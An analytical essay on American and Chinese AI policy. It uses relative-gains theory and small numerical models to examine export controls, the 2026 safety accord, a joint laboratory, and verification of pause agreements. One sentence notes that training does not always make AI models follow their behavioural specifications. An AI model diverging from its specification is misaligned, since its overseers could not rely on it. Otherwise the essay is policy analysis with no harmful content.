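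## What American and Chinese AI policy shows about motives

Governments do not publish the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept, so analysts have to infer their motives from what they say and do. A government that takes risks with AI may want its country to be first, or it may fear what a stronger rival could do by force. It may also expect large benefits at home, think the danger is small, or be giving AI companies what they want. Preemption can add to any of these motives.

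| Reason for accepting the risk | What the government should do |
|---|---|
| Standing | Keep racing even if its rival stops and could not attack |
| Fear of force | Withhold technology with military uses, but trade in other goods |
| Its own gains | Sell its rival whatever is profitable, and slow down if the benefits no longer justify the risk |
| A belief that the risk is small | Become more cautious when evidence of danger appears |
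| Industry's influence | Avoid rules that cost companies money, including limits on their exports |

Speeches are poor evidence for distinguishing between these motives, because an official who wants the prestige of being first has good reason to talk about national security instead. Decisions in which a government gives up something it wants are better evidence.

The belief that the risk is small is the hardest explanation to rule out. By the earlier formula, a government with a k of 0 that puts the risk at 10 percent needs a gain of at least 11 percent of everything it stands to lose. If it puts the risk at 1 percent, a gain of just over 1 percent is enough. Showing that a government took a risk for the sake of standing therefore requires knowing its own estimate of the risk, not just outside experts' estimates.

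### The American aim of a large lead

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

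Sullivan's aim had no upper limit, which sounds like a wish for standing, since states in Waltz's theory want to be only somewhat stronger than their rivals. But he was speaking of a few technologies with many military uses, and a government that did not know how much of a lead would keep it safe might also want the largest lead it could get.

Biden's policy at home suggests that his administration had aims besides winning. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the administration saw AI as a race that America could lead but would not necessarily win. It tried to delay China's most advanced AI while promoting safe development in the United States. These policies support each other, since a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. A government that feared both China and an AI accident would adopt similar policies.

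The Trump administration talks much more about winning. Its AI *Action Plan* of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race", and the plan's opening statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The plan also aims to stop America's adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". A government that wanted only absolute gains would not object to free-riding that did it no harm, but it might object if copying reduced its companies' profits or gave an enemy better weapons.

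The plan promises that victory will bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". That phrase covers absolute gains, bargaining power and fear of attack, so it doesn't show which of them the government would give up for another. The plan also addresses danger. AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists support for interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), evaluations and biosecurity. Werbach adds that the administration narrowed the government's work on AI standards to cybersecurity and alignment, areas in which a catastrophe could undermine national security. The administration seems to have cared less about harms such as bias and loss of privacy, which would not affect who won.

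### Selling chips to a rival

Export controls should reveal more about motives than plans do, because every chip the American government keeps from China is a sale an American company loses. American policy has changed direction several times since 2025. In April of that year the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier rules. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent.

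These reversals could have happened without a change in k. Suppose that selling some chips would bring the United States 1 and China 3. By Grieco's formula, the United States refuses if its k is above 0.5. If officials then decide that China could soon make chips nearly as good, they may lower their estimate of China's gain to 1.5, and the United States will refuse only if its k is above 2. A government with a k of 1 would forbid the sale at first and later allow it.

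The government's share of the revenue is harder to explain this way. It moves money from Nvidia to the Treasury but doesn't make the chips any less useful to China's army. To a state that acted as a single decision-maker, the transfer would matter only if it changed the price or number of chips sold. If the payment helped win approval, money mattered in a way that neither Waltz's theory nor Grieco's would predict.

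Officials also had a strategic argument for selling. Werbach quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who described a contest between American and Chinese "AI stacks", meaning the chips, models and software that people build on. On this view, America wins if the whole world, including China, uses its technology, and the sales preserve its leverage. The same sale might therefore serve Nvidia's profits, the government's revenue and America's relative position. An observer could tell which of these motivated the sale only if they conflicted, for instance if selling were profitable but made China less dependent on American technology.

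In practice, few chips seem to have reached China. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the licensed chips were still not shipping in September 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed a lack of Chinese orders. He said China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, China is giving up useful computing power now so that the United States can't cut off its supply later. That fits a concern for security or bargaining power better than it fits simply pursuing immediate gains. But Bessent has an interest in saying that American restrictions did not cause the shortage.

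On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The owners of those data centres will presumably lose some business, so industry's influence does not fully explain American policy. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His argument for keeping the lead is about force and does not depend on prestige.

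The strongest evidence that the United States is motivated more by fear than by standing may come from trade in other goods. While it was restricting chips, it was also negotiating lower tariffs with China. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on recommendations for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of "nonsensitive" goods in each direction. China also plans to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. A government that feared military uses would separate sensitive goods from nonsensitive ones, much as Grinberg found for states at war, but a government that resented every Chinese gain would not.

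The trade record does not rule out a desire for standing in AI itself. Importing cheap consumer goods brings little prestige, but being first to build superintelligence might bring more than the Moon landing did. The record is therefore weaker evidence against a high k for one famous technology than against a high k for everything.

### Chinese plans and statements

China also wants to lead in AI, and its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Werbach quotes Xi Jinping's call to "take the lead and win advantages" in the field, as well as official descriptions of AI as both "a new focus of international competition" and "a powerful engine of economic development". As in the American plan, relative and absolute gains both appear.

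Werbach thinks the Chinese view, like Biden's, treats AI as a field to lead in and does not imagine a final victory. He also reports that artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters less to leading Chinese developers than to American ones. If Chinese officials share this outlook, they may see less reason to hurry, because they would not expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything. In Tan's model, this would mean a larger S, the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second.

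China has regulated AI more actively than the United States, with laws, ethical guidelines and requirements for services such as public chatbots. These measures show that the government will accept some burden on its companies in return for control. They are weaker evidence that it fears a catastrophe, since a government may regulate chatbots mainly because of the political content they produce.

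Xi has spoken more cautiously about AI than Trump. At their White House meeting on 24 September 2026, he said AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should not "guard against each other", according to the Chinese account quoted by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. This may not mean that Xi takes the danger more seriously, because China might call for cooperation whatever it believed about the risk. China is behind in computing power and, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) notes, objects to American controls on chips, so it would benefit if the United States slowed down or stopped guarding its technology.

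Chinese scholars have made a more detailed case. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University, Xiao argues that the idea of a race changes how governments behave. Speed becomes the priority, companies and officials share less information, and each country starts to see the other's precautions as hostile moves. A leader who proposes cooperation may then seem to be giving up an advantage. In Grieco's formula, talk of a race would raise k, so k would not be fixed for either country.

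Xiao also worries that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and would have little time to check. Talks about incidents would help with this even if both governments cared only about their own safety. Xiao accepts that the countries will keep competing, but wants them to manage risks separately from their competition over capabilities. That may be difficult when the same model can find flaws in a country's own software and in its rival's. The essay is one scholar's view, and it does not show that Chinese officials would accept slower progress.

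### What the American accord leaves out

In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a hoax and told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology, as Stan reports. His administration has been more cautious in practice. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, after AI systems appeared that could find security flaws very quickly. A government that cared only about winning might have left such models alone. This caution fits a fear of accidents, but it also fits a fear of force, because officials could see the models as weapons that an enemy might use.

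On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists these as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves room for later laws.

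Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In his model, if development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a common rule on the pace of research would reduce that risk to 4.1 percent. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent would reduce it only to 53.6 percent.

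A government that believed these figures and still refused to limit the speed of development would be accepting an enormous risk, but it might do so without caring about standing. Gan's common rule would add 51 months to an 18-month development period, and American models are probably only three to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the rule bound only American companies, China could overtake them long before it ended. A government that feared conquest might reject the rule for that reason alone, though it would then have good reason to seek a rule that also bound China.

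The accord also fits what the companies wanted. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres on the same day and planned a ten-person safety board. But at least one company wanted more from the accord. Dario Amodei, whose company signed it, called it only "a start".

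If the administration had an extremely high k, it should have resisted even these controls, because they imposed a cost on American companies but not on Chinese ones. But voluntary audits are cheap, so even a government with a k of 3, which would weigh that cost four times as heavily as a government with a k of 0, might accept them for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

### What the two governments agreed

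Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September, according to the White House, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

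The two governments described the September talks differently, and each presented the other as supporting its own policy. In the Chinese account, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the countries should strengthen their cooperation. Hours before the meeting, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements.

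The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This would extend an understanding from late 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. The leaders still disagreed on wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

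Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and he is largely right when it comes to inferring motives. If the agreement restrained both armies equally, it would leave the gap between them unchanged, so a government could accept it at any k. It also leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. The agreement therefore suggests that both governments see some shared danger, but it doesn't show how much advantage either would give up to avoid it. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

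### Polls that mention China

Elected leaders may also race because voters want them to. Polls for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours a more cautious approach to AI, give some idea of how much mentioning China affects voters' answers. In a 2023 poll that asked about the pace of AI development in general, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow it down and 8 percent to speed it up.

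In 2024, when the institute asked a poll question that named China, 23 percent wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Fifty percent wanted it to use its lead to stop any country from building a very powerful system, through safety restrictions and testing.

Support for speed was nearly three times as high when the question mentioned China, but the polls also differed in date and in the choices they offered. The cautious answer in 2024 would have restrained China as well as the United States, so someone who cared greatly about relative gains could have chosen it. Neither poll measured whether people would slow American AI if China gained as a result. A pollster could find out by adding that condition to the question for a random half of respondents and changing nothing else.

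Even so, these results make it hard to argue that voters forced the administration to put speed first. More than twice as many respondents preferred restrictions as preferred a race, even when the race promised a decisive advantage over China. But both polls are now old, and the AI failures of 2026 may have changed people's minds.

### Whether either government took a risk for standing

Trump's rejection of global controls may not show that he values winning over safety, though it looks like the clearest sign of it. If he feared only that China would overtake America, he should have been interested in a limit that bound both countries. But a leader who valued standing might have been interested too, because a mutual pause would preserve America's lead.

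In the earlier example, the stronger state had 1.2 and its rival had 1. A k of 3 made the stronger state accept more risk because only that state expected to gain 0.10. If the United States were the stronger state and China would also gain 0.10, a k of 3 would lower the highest risk America would accept from 7.7 to 5.3 percent, because a catastrophe would also destroy a lead that America valued. A wish for standing therefore explains the refusal of a mutual pause only if the government expects to pull further ahead. Doubts about whether China would comply, or a belief that the danger is a hoax, would be a simpler explanation.

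There is some direct evidence that Trump values standing. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Berkowitz reports Trump's view that beating China is the main thing that matters in the race. A legacy is a personal form of standing, and it could matter to a president even if China posed no threat. But neither report shows how much risk Trump would accept for standing. He says the risk is close to zero, and a government with no concern for relative gains would also go ahead at that level of risk.

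Trump's belief about the risk may depend on his wish to win. People often find reasons to doubt a danger that would require them to give up something they want. If this is true of Trump, a concern for standing could increase the risk that America takes by lowering his estimate of δ, without raising the δ* he would admit to. To an observer, the government would then appear to be seeking absolute gains and to be badly informed.

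Chinese policy provides no clearer case. China has sought leadership in AI and has turned down some American chips, but neither shows that it accepted a greater risk of catastrophe. Wanting independence from a hostile supplier is enough to explain why it turned down the chips.

Neither country's public record shows the government accepting a risk for the sake of standing when it believed its own gains could not justify that risk. Fear of force explains more of the record than standing does, particularly the different treatment of chips and coal, though the payments for chip licences and the mildness of the accord suggest that money and industry also matter. Internal documents might settle more of the question, especially if they recorded both an official estimate of the risk and the reasons for rejecting a slower course.

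## Which AI safety agreements rivals can accept

A government's motives also affect which AI agreements it will accept. If a catastrophe would hurt two rivals equally, reducing the risk helps them equally, so concern for relative gains gives neither a reason to refuse. Any relative loss has to come from another part of the agreement, which may require one state to slow down more than the other, reveal more of its secrets, or trust a rival that can cheat more easily.

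As before, the present is worth 1 to each state and a catastrophe is worth 0. An agreement that cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent then raises each state's average utility from 0.90 to 0.95, whatever its k. If each state gives up 0.02, both are still better off than without the agreement, at 0.931. But if only one gives up 0.02, its average utility is 0.95 × (0.98 − 0.02k), so it refuses once k exceeds about 1.6, even though it gives up the same amount for the same reduction in risk.

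### How many rivals a state watches

Snidal found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two competitors. To illustrate, the table uses a hypothetical deal in which state A gains 3, state B gains 5, and any other states gain nothing. It compares A's gain with the average gain of all the other states.

| Number of states | Average gain of the others | A's relative gain |
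|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | +1.75 |

With two states, A's utility from the deal is 3 − 2k, so A refuses if k is above 1.5. With three or more states, A accepts at any k because it gains on the others taken together.

Grieco's k differs from one partner to another, however, so a state may care a lot about one dangerous rival's gains and very little about everyone else's. If A gives B a weight of w and divides the remaining weight among states that gain nothing, A's relative gain is 3 − 5w, which is negative when w exceeds 0.6. At a weight of 0.9, A considers itself 1.5 behind, whether the world has five states or 150.

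Snidal defended his result in the exchange between Grieco and colleagues, but he had already acknowledged in his original article that relative gains might affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more important than the others.

Mosher (2003) made a different criticism in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now come from the breakup of old ones. Suppose A and B start with 100 each, and a deal makes A 3 percent richer and B 5 percent richer. If B then splits into two states with 50 each and A makes the same deal with one of them, that state grows by 10 percent and the other doesn't grow. The two states' average gain is still 5 percent, 2 points more than A's. Splitting B into four would not change this. Mosher concluded that relative gains concerns can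 continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises.

Safety raises a further problem because it is largely a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. CORDIS's project summary, *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, reports that a master's dissertation found Snidal's conclusions wrong for public goods shared by many states. Suppose A spends 2 on a precaution that is worth 3 to every state. A ends up with 1 and every other state with 3, so A is 2 behind the others' average, however many states there are. The trade deal improved A's relative position because some states got nothing from it, whereas every state benefits from the precaution.

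AI is much closer to the two-state case than to the many-state case. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls the United States and China the two dominant actors in both AI development and geopolitics. Even if many other countries signed an agreement, these two might remain just as worried about each other.

### What each kind of cooperation gives away

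Working together on safety can also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers of joint work in four areas of research. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

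| Area | What a rival might gain | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Details of chips and data centre security, or a hidden way to fake compliance | Checking only agreed facts, and developing the tools in public |
| Protocols | Standards that favour its own companies | Writing down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Computing power or software that it can put to other uses | Sharing testing software rather than computers |
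| Evaluations | Ways to get better performance out of a model | Testing for bias or falsehood rather than skill at cyberattacks |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the more suitable areas for cooperation. A protocol, such as a common definition of an AI incident, can usually draw only on shared knowledge. Verification often means confirming a claim a country has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and this need not reveal how the model works. They compared verification with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

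Evaluations are riskier because testers may improve a model's abilities in the process of measuring them. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. A rival could also use a good test of a dangerous ability as a training target. Many tests are harmless, so Bucknall and colleagues do not say that countries should avoid this work.

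"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares the risks of cooperation and leaves its benefits for others to study, so an area it finds suitable for cooperation might still do little for safety. For example, two governments that write down safety practices both already know may not make anyone much safer. Cooperation on verification is more promising, because other agreements depend on each side being able to check that the other complies.

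RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects, because many safety methods can also make AI more useful to a rival. Training a model on people's ratings can make the model respect freedom or follow Communist Party ideology. In a few cases, research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

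The usual precedent for sharing safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. But it did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Making AI safer might likewise encourage an army to use it where it would otherwise be too unreliable.

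RAND prefers talks about risk management, incident reporting and which AI abilities should cause alarm. The United States might learn more than it taught in such talks, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting. RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most American methods anyway, but replies that a lead of a few months could still be important if progress became much faster.

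How much a government will let a rival gain from a shared safety technique depends on k. Suppose sharing a technique would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent but also add 0.05 to the value of the rival's position. The government's utility would go from 0.90 to 0.92 × (1 − 0.05k), so it would share the technique only if k were below about 0.43. If sharing added only 0.01 to the rival's position, the government would share at any k below about 2.2. Governments that distrust each other may therefore exchange methods that make AI safer without making it much more powerful.

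Monitoring military AI is harder because it requires inspecting the same models and computers that companies use. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone". They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. This might ease the fear of attack, but it would do less to prevent a shared catastrophe, since people could lose control of a civilian system as easily as a military one.

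### Why an equal delay may be unequal

Pausing AI development for the same length of time seems the simplest way to preserve two countries' positions. Suppose A has reached level 60 in AI and B has reached level 50, and the first to reach 100 gains a decisive advantage. A advances by 2 levels a month. B advances by 1, but in a year, new chips will raise its pace to 2 levels a month.

Without an agreement, A reaches level 100 after 20 months. B reaches 62 after a year and 100 after 31 months, so A finishes 11 months ahead. If both stop research for a year while B keeps installing its chips, A reaches 100 after 32 months and B after 37. The pause delays A by 12 months but B by only 6, because B would have advanced slowly that year while installing its chips. A still leads by 10 levels when the pause ends, but it now finishes only 5 months ahead.

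The result reverses if A installs the chips instead. If A's speed doubles to 4 after a year and B's stays at 1, the pause increases A's margin from 34 to 40 months. This case may be closer to the present, because Nvidia makes many more chips than Huawei. China would then have reason to object to a research pause that let both countries keep building data centres.

The two governments could limit computing power instead, but they would have to decide how. Suppose A has 14 units and B has 1, roughly the ratio between SpaceX's Colossus 2 and the Horinger data centre. If each may use half of what it has, A is left with 7 and B with 0.5. A still has 14 times as much as B, so by percentages, which Mosher favours, neither side's relative position has changed. By Grieco's formula, which uses differences, A's lead has fallen from 13 to 6.5. An equal limit of 1 unit each would remove the lead. A would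 therefore prefer the proportional limit and B the equal one, even if they agreed completely about the danger.

The leader might be able to keep its lead if it shared the benefits, which would also lower the amount of risk that a government with a high k (a strong concern for relative gains) is willing to accept. But sharing may not satisfy a rival that fears attack, because a country can export cheap medicine and still use its best models for war.

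A promise not to use force would address that fear more directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might commit itself not to use an AI lead to threaten other states' survival. One idea is to write respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how models should behave, but training does not always make models follow their specifications. A government could also rewrite a specification later, so a rival would need a way to check the models in use.

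In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) likewise want the United States to assure China's leaders that it does not mean to destabilise their authority. They argue that the two countries share an interest in human survival and disagree mainly over relative gains and the distribution of power. This reassurance, like the guarantee against attack discussed earlier, would lower only the part of k that comes from fear.

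### The joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China build the world's best AI laboratory together. It would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would adapt each new model into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would each get roughly half of the computing power for running the models.

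Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI has many uses besides war. Giving up missiles frees money for things like schools, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines and inventions it might have brought. They also reject a simple promise to exchange models, because either country could secretly keep a better one for itself. A joint laboratory would make secrecy less tempting, since a separate national project would have to outdo the world's best researchers and largest stock of chips.

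The equal split is much more attractive to the country that has less. Suppose the United States has 8 units of computing power and China has 2, and the laboratory would give each country 5 units and an extra benefit of b. By Grieco's formula, the United States has a utility of 8 + 6k now and would have 5 + b with the laboratory, so it agrees only if b is at least 3 + 6k. That minimum is 3 when k is 0 and 9 when k is 1. China would agree at any b, because it would gain in both absolute and relative terms.

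The proposal also carries most of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues described, since the two countries would share computers, methods and people. Goldstein and Salib count the exchange of ideas between researchers as an advantage because they want the countries to advance together, but an American government that wanted to stay ahead would see it as a transfer of technology. The laboratory therefore seems best suited to rivals that are already nearly equal, or to a leader that thinks its lead is about to disappear. Even then, each country would want to know that the other had no larger project elsewhere.

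### Catching a cheat in time

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. Computing power is the obvious thing to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. *The Closing Window* suggests that the two countries begin by telling each other where their main data centres are and what their AI can do. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check compliance with nuclear agreements.

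Sceptics reply that governments will refuse any monitoring that exposes trade secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports this objection but disputes that it makes a slowdown unworkable. Even monitoring that protects secrets has to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a follower that secretly broke an agreement to pause AI development would take to catch up with the leader. In the paper's model, the follower starts six months behind, and both sides agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. It gains less from these ideas as the gap narrows, so a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to draw level.

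But both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. After a year of compliance, a country that began cheating would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years, 5.7. The leader would then have half as long to discover the cheating and respond, even though its lead had not shrunk.

In an illustrative game, Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country and a race at 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and its victim gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts development and both get 1. Let p be the chance of this. Cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so a country does at least as well by complying when

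p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 0.32

The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must work to keep p at 32 percent. The table uses Gan's baseline monitoring cost, which each country must bear.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to draw level | Cost of monitoring | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
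| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Shortly before month 19, the value of restraint falls below 1, the value of a race, and the countries stop paying for monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until nearly month 32 of the planned 36. If it cost twice as much, they would never start paying. If the leader needed two months to restart its own research, they would stop paying earlier, at about month 11.

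Rivals find it harder to agree when they are more equal. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost the two could never agree. An American government that hoped for a pause might therefore want to limit China's access to chips to make an agreement easier to reach, rather than to win. China would probably see this as an attempt to hold it back.

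Gan suggests that the agreement also commit both countries to the same safety research. This research would make the pause safer, which raises its value without changing what a country would gain by cheating. In the example, this extends the limit from about month 19 to month 25. A government can also accept this term at any k, provided both countries pay the same.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. At a p of 32 percent, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times out of three, which a nervous government might find intolerable. The cost of monitoring also includes only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn.

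The payoffs assume a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, while Gan's simulation of AI development puts it at 80 percent. The higher risk gives both countries more reason to want a pause but makes one harder to enforce. A leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and at the baseline cost the agreement then works only until about month 10.

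Gan's countries have a k of 0. At a k of 1, mutual restraint is still worth 2.5 and a race 1, because the two countries do equally well in each. But successful cheating is worth 3.2 + (3.2 − 0.6), or 5.8. Inspectors would need a 69 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, and that much monitoring would cost 2.6 at the start of the pause, more than the 1.5 that each country gains from restraint. At the baseline cost, any k above about 0.28 prevents the agreement. Two governments could therefore agree that a pause would benefit them equally and still fail to negotiate one, because each would value getting ahead too much for the other to trust it.

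### Bargaining over a lasting agreement

Even a verifiable agreement can come in several versions, and the two sides may prefer different ones. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states must first settle on a version and then enforce it. Caring about the future makes enforcement easier, as Keohane said, but it also makes states bargain harder, since they will live with the terms for longer.

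In Fearon's model, two states can cooperate on terms that favour one or terms that favour the other, and each waits for the other to give in. Let y be the yearly difference between the better and the worse terms, n what the two states together lose each year without an agreement, and i the yearly rate at which they discount the future. (A low i means that they care a lot about the future.) If cooperation produces 1 a year for them to divide and neither gives in at once, the average delay in years is

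y/(i(1 + n − y))

Suppose an AI treaty has two possible versions. One would give the United States 0.6 a year and China 0.4, and the other would reverse these amounts, so y is 0.2. If n is also 0.2 and i is 10 percent, the average delay before they agree is two years. If i is 2 percent, the average delay is ten years. Governments with the lower i are more patient, which would make it easier for them to keep the treaty, but they take longer to settle who gets the extra 0.2.

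Fearon thought that each side waiting for the other to give in might explain the early Cold War better than fear of cheating does. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He knew the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviets to give in first. An American official who thinks China will stay short of chips has a similar reason to wait. So does a Chinese official who expects China's chip industry to catch up, and both can wait for years before one of them turns out to be wrong.

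A serious shared danger should shorten the wait by raising n, but only if both governments believe in the danger. If n were 1.2 instead of 0.2, the average delay at an i of 10 percent would fall from two years to one. Fearon treats the state that loses less from having no agreement as the more powerful one, so a government has some reason to sound less frightened than it is, and a leader may improve his bargaining position by calling the risk a hoax.

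Narrowing the difference between the versions would also help. Fearon pointed out that unequal gains block a deal only if states cannot divide them in a way that preserves their bargaining power. Computing power is easy to divide, so the United States and China could settle on a limit between the equal and proportional ones. They could also start with a pause of a few months, which would leave less to fight over. But they would have to bargain again at each renewal, when one of them might have many more chips.

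Including more countries in a negotiation can discourage a state from holding out, because the others may go ahead without it. During the talks that led to the Single European Act of 1986, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Neither the United States nor China faces that threat over AI, because an agreement without either of them would do little to prevent a catastrophe.
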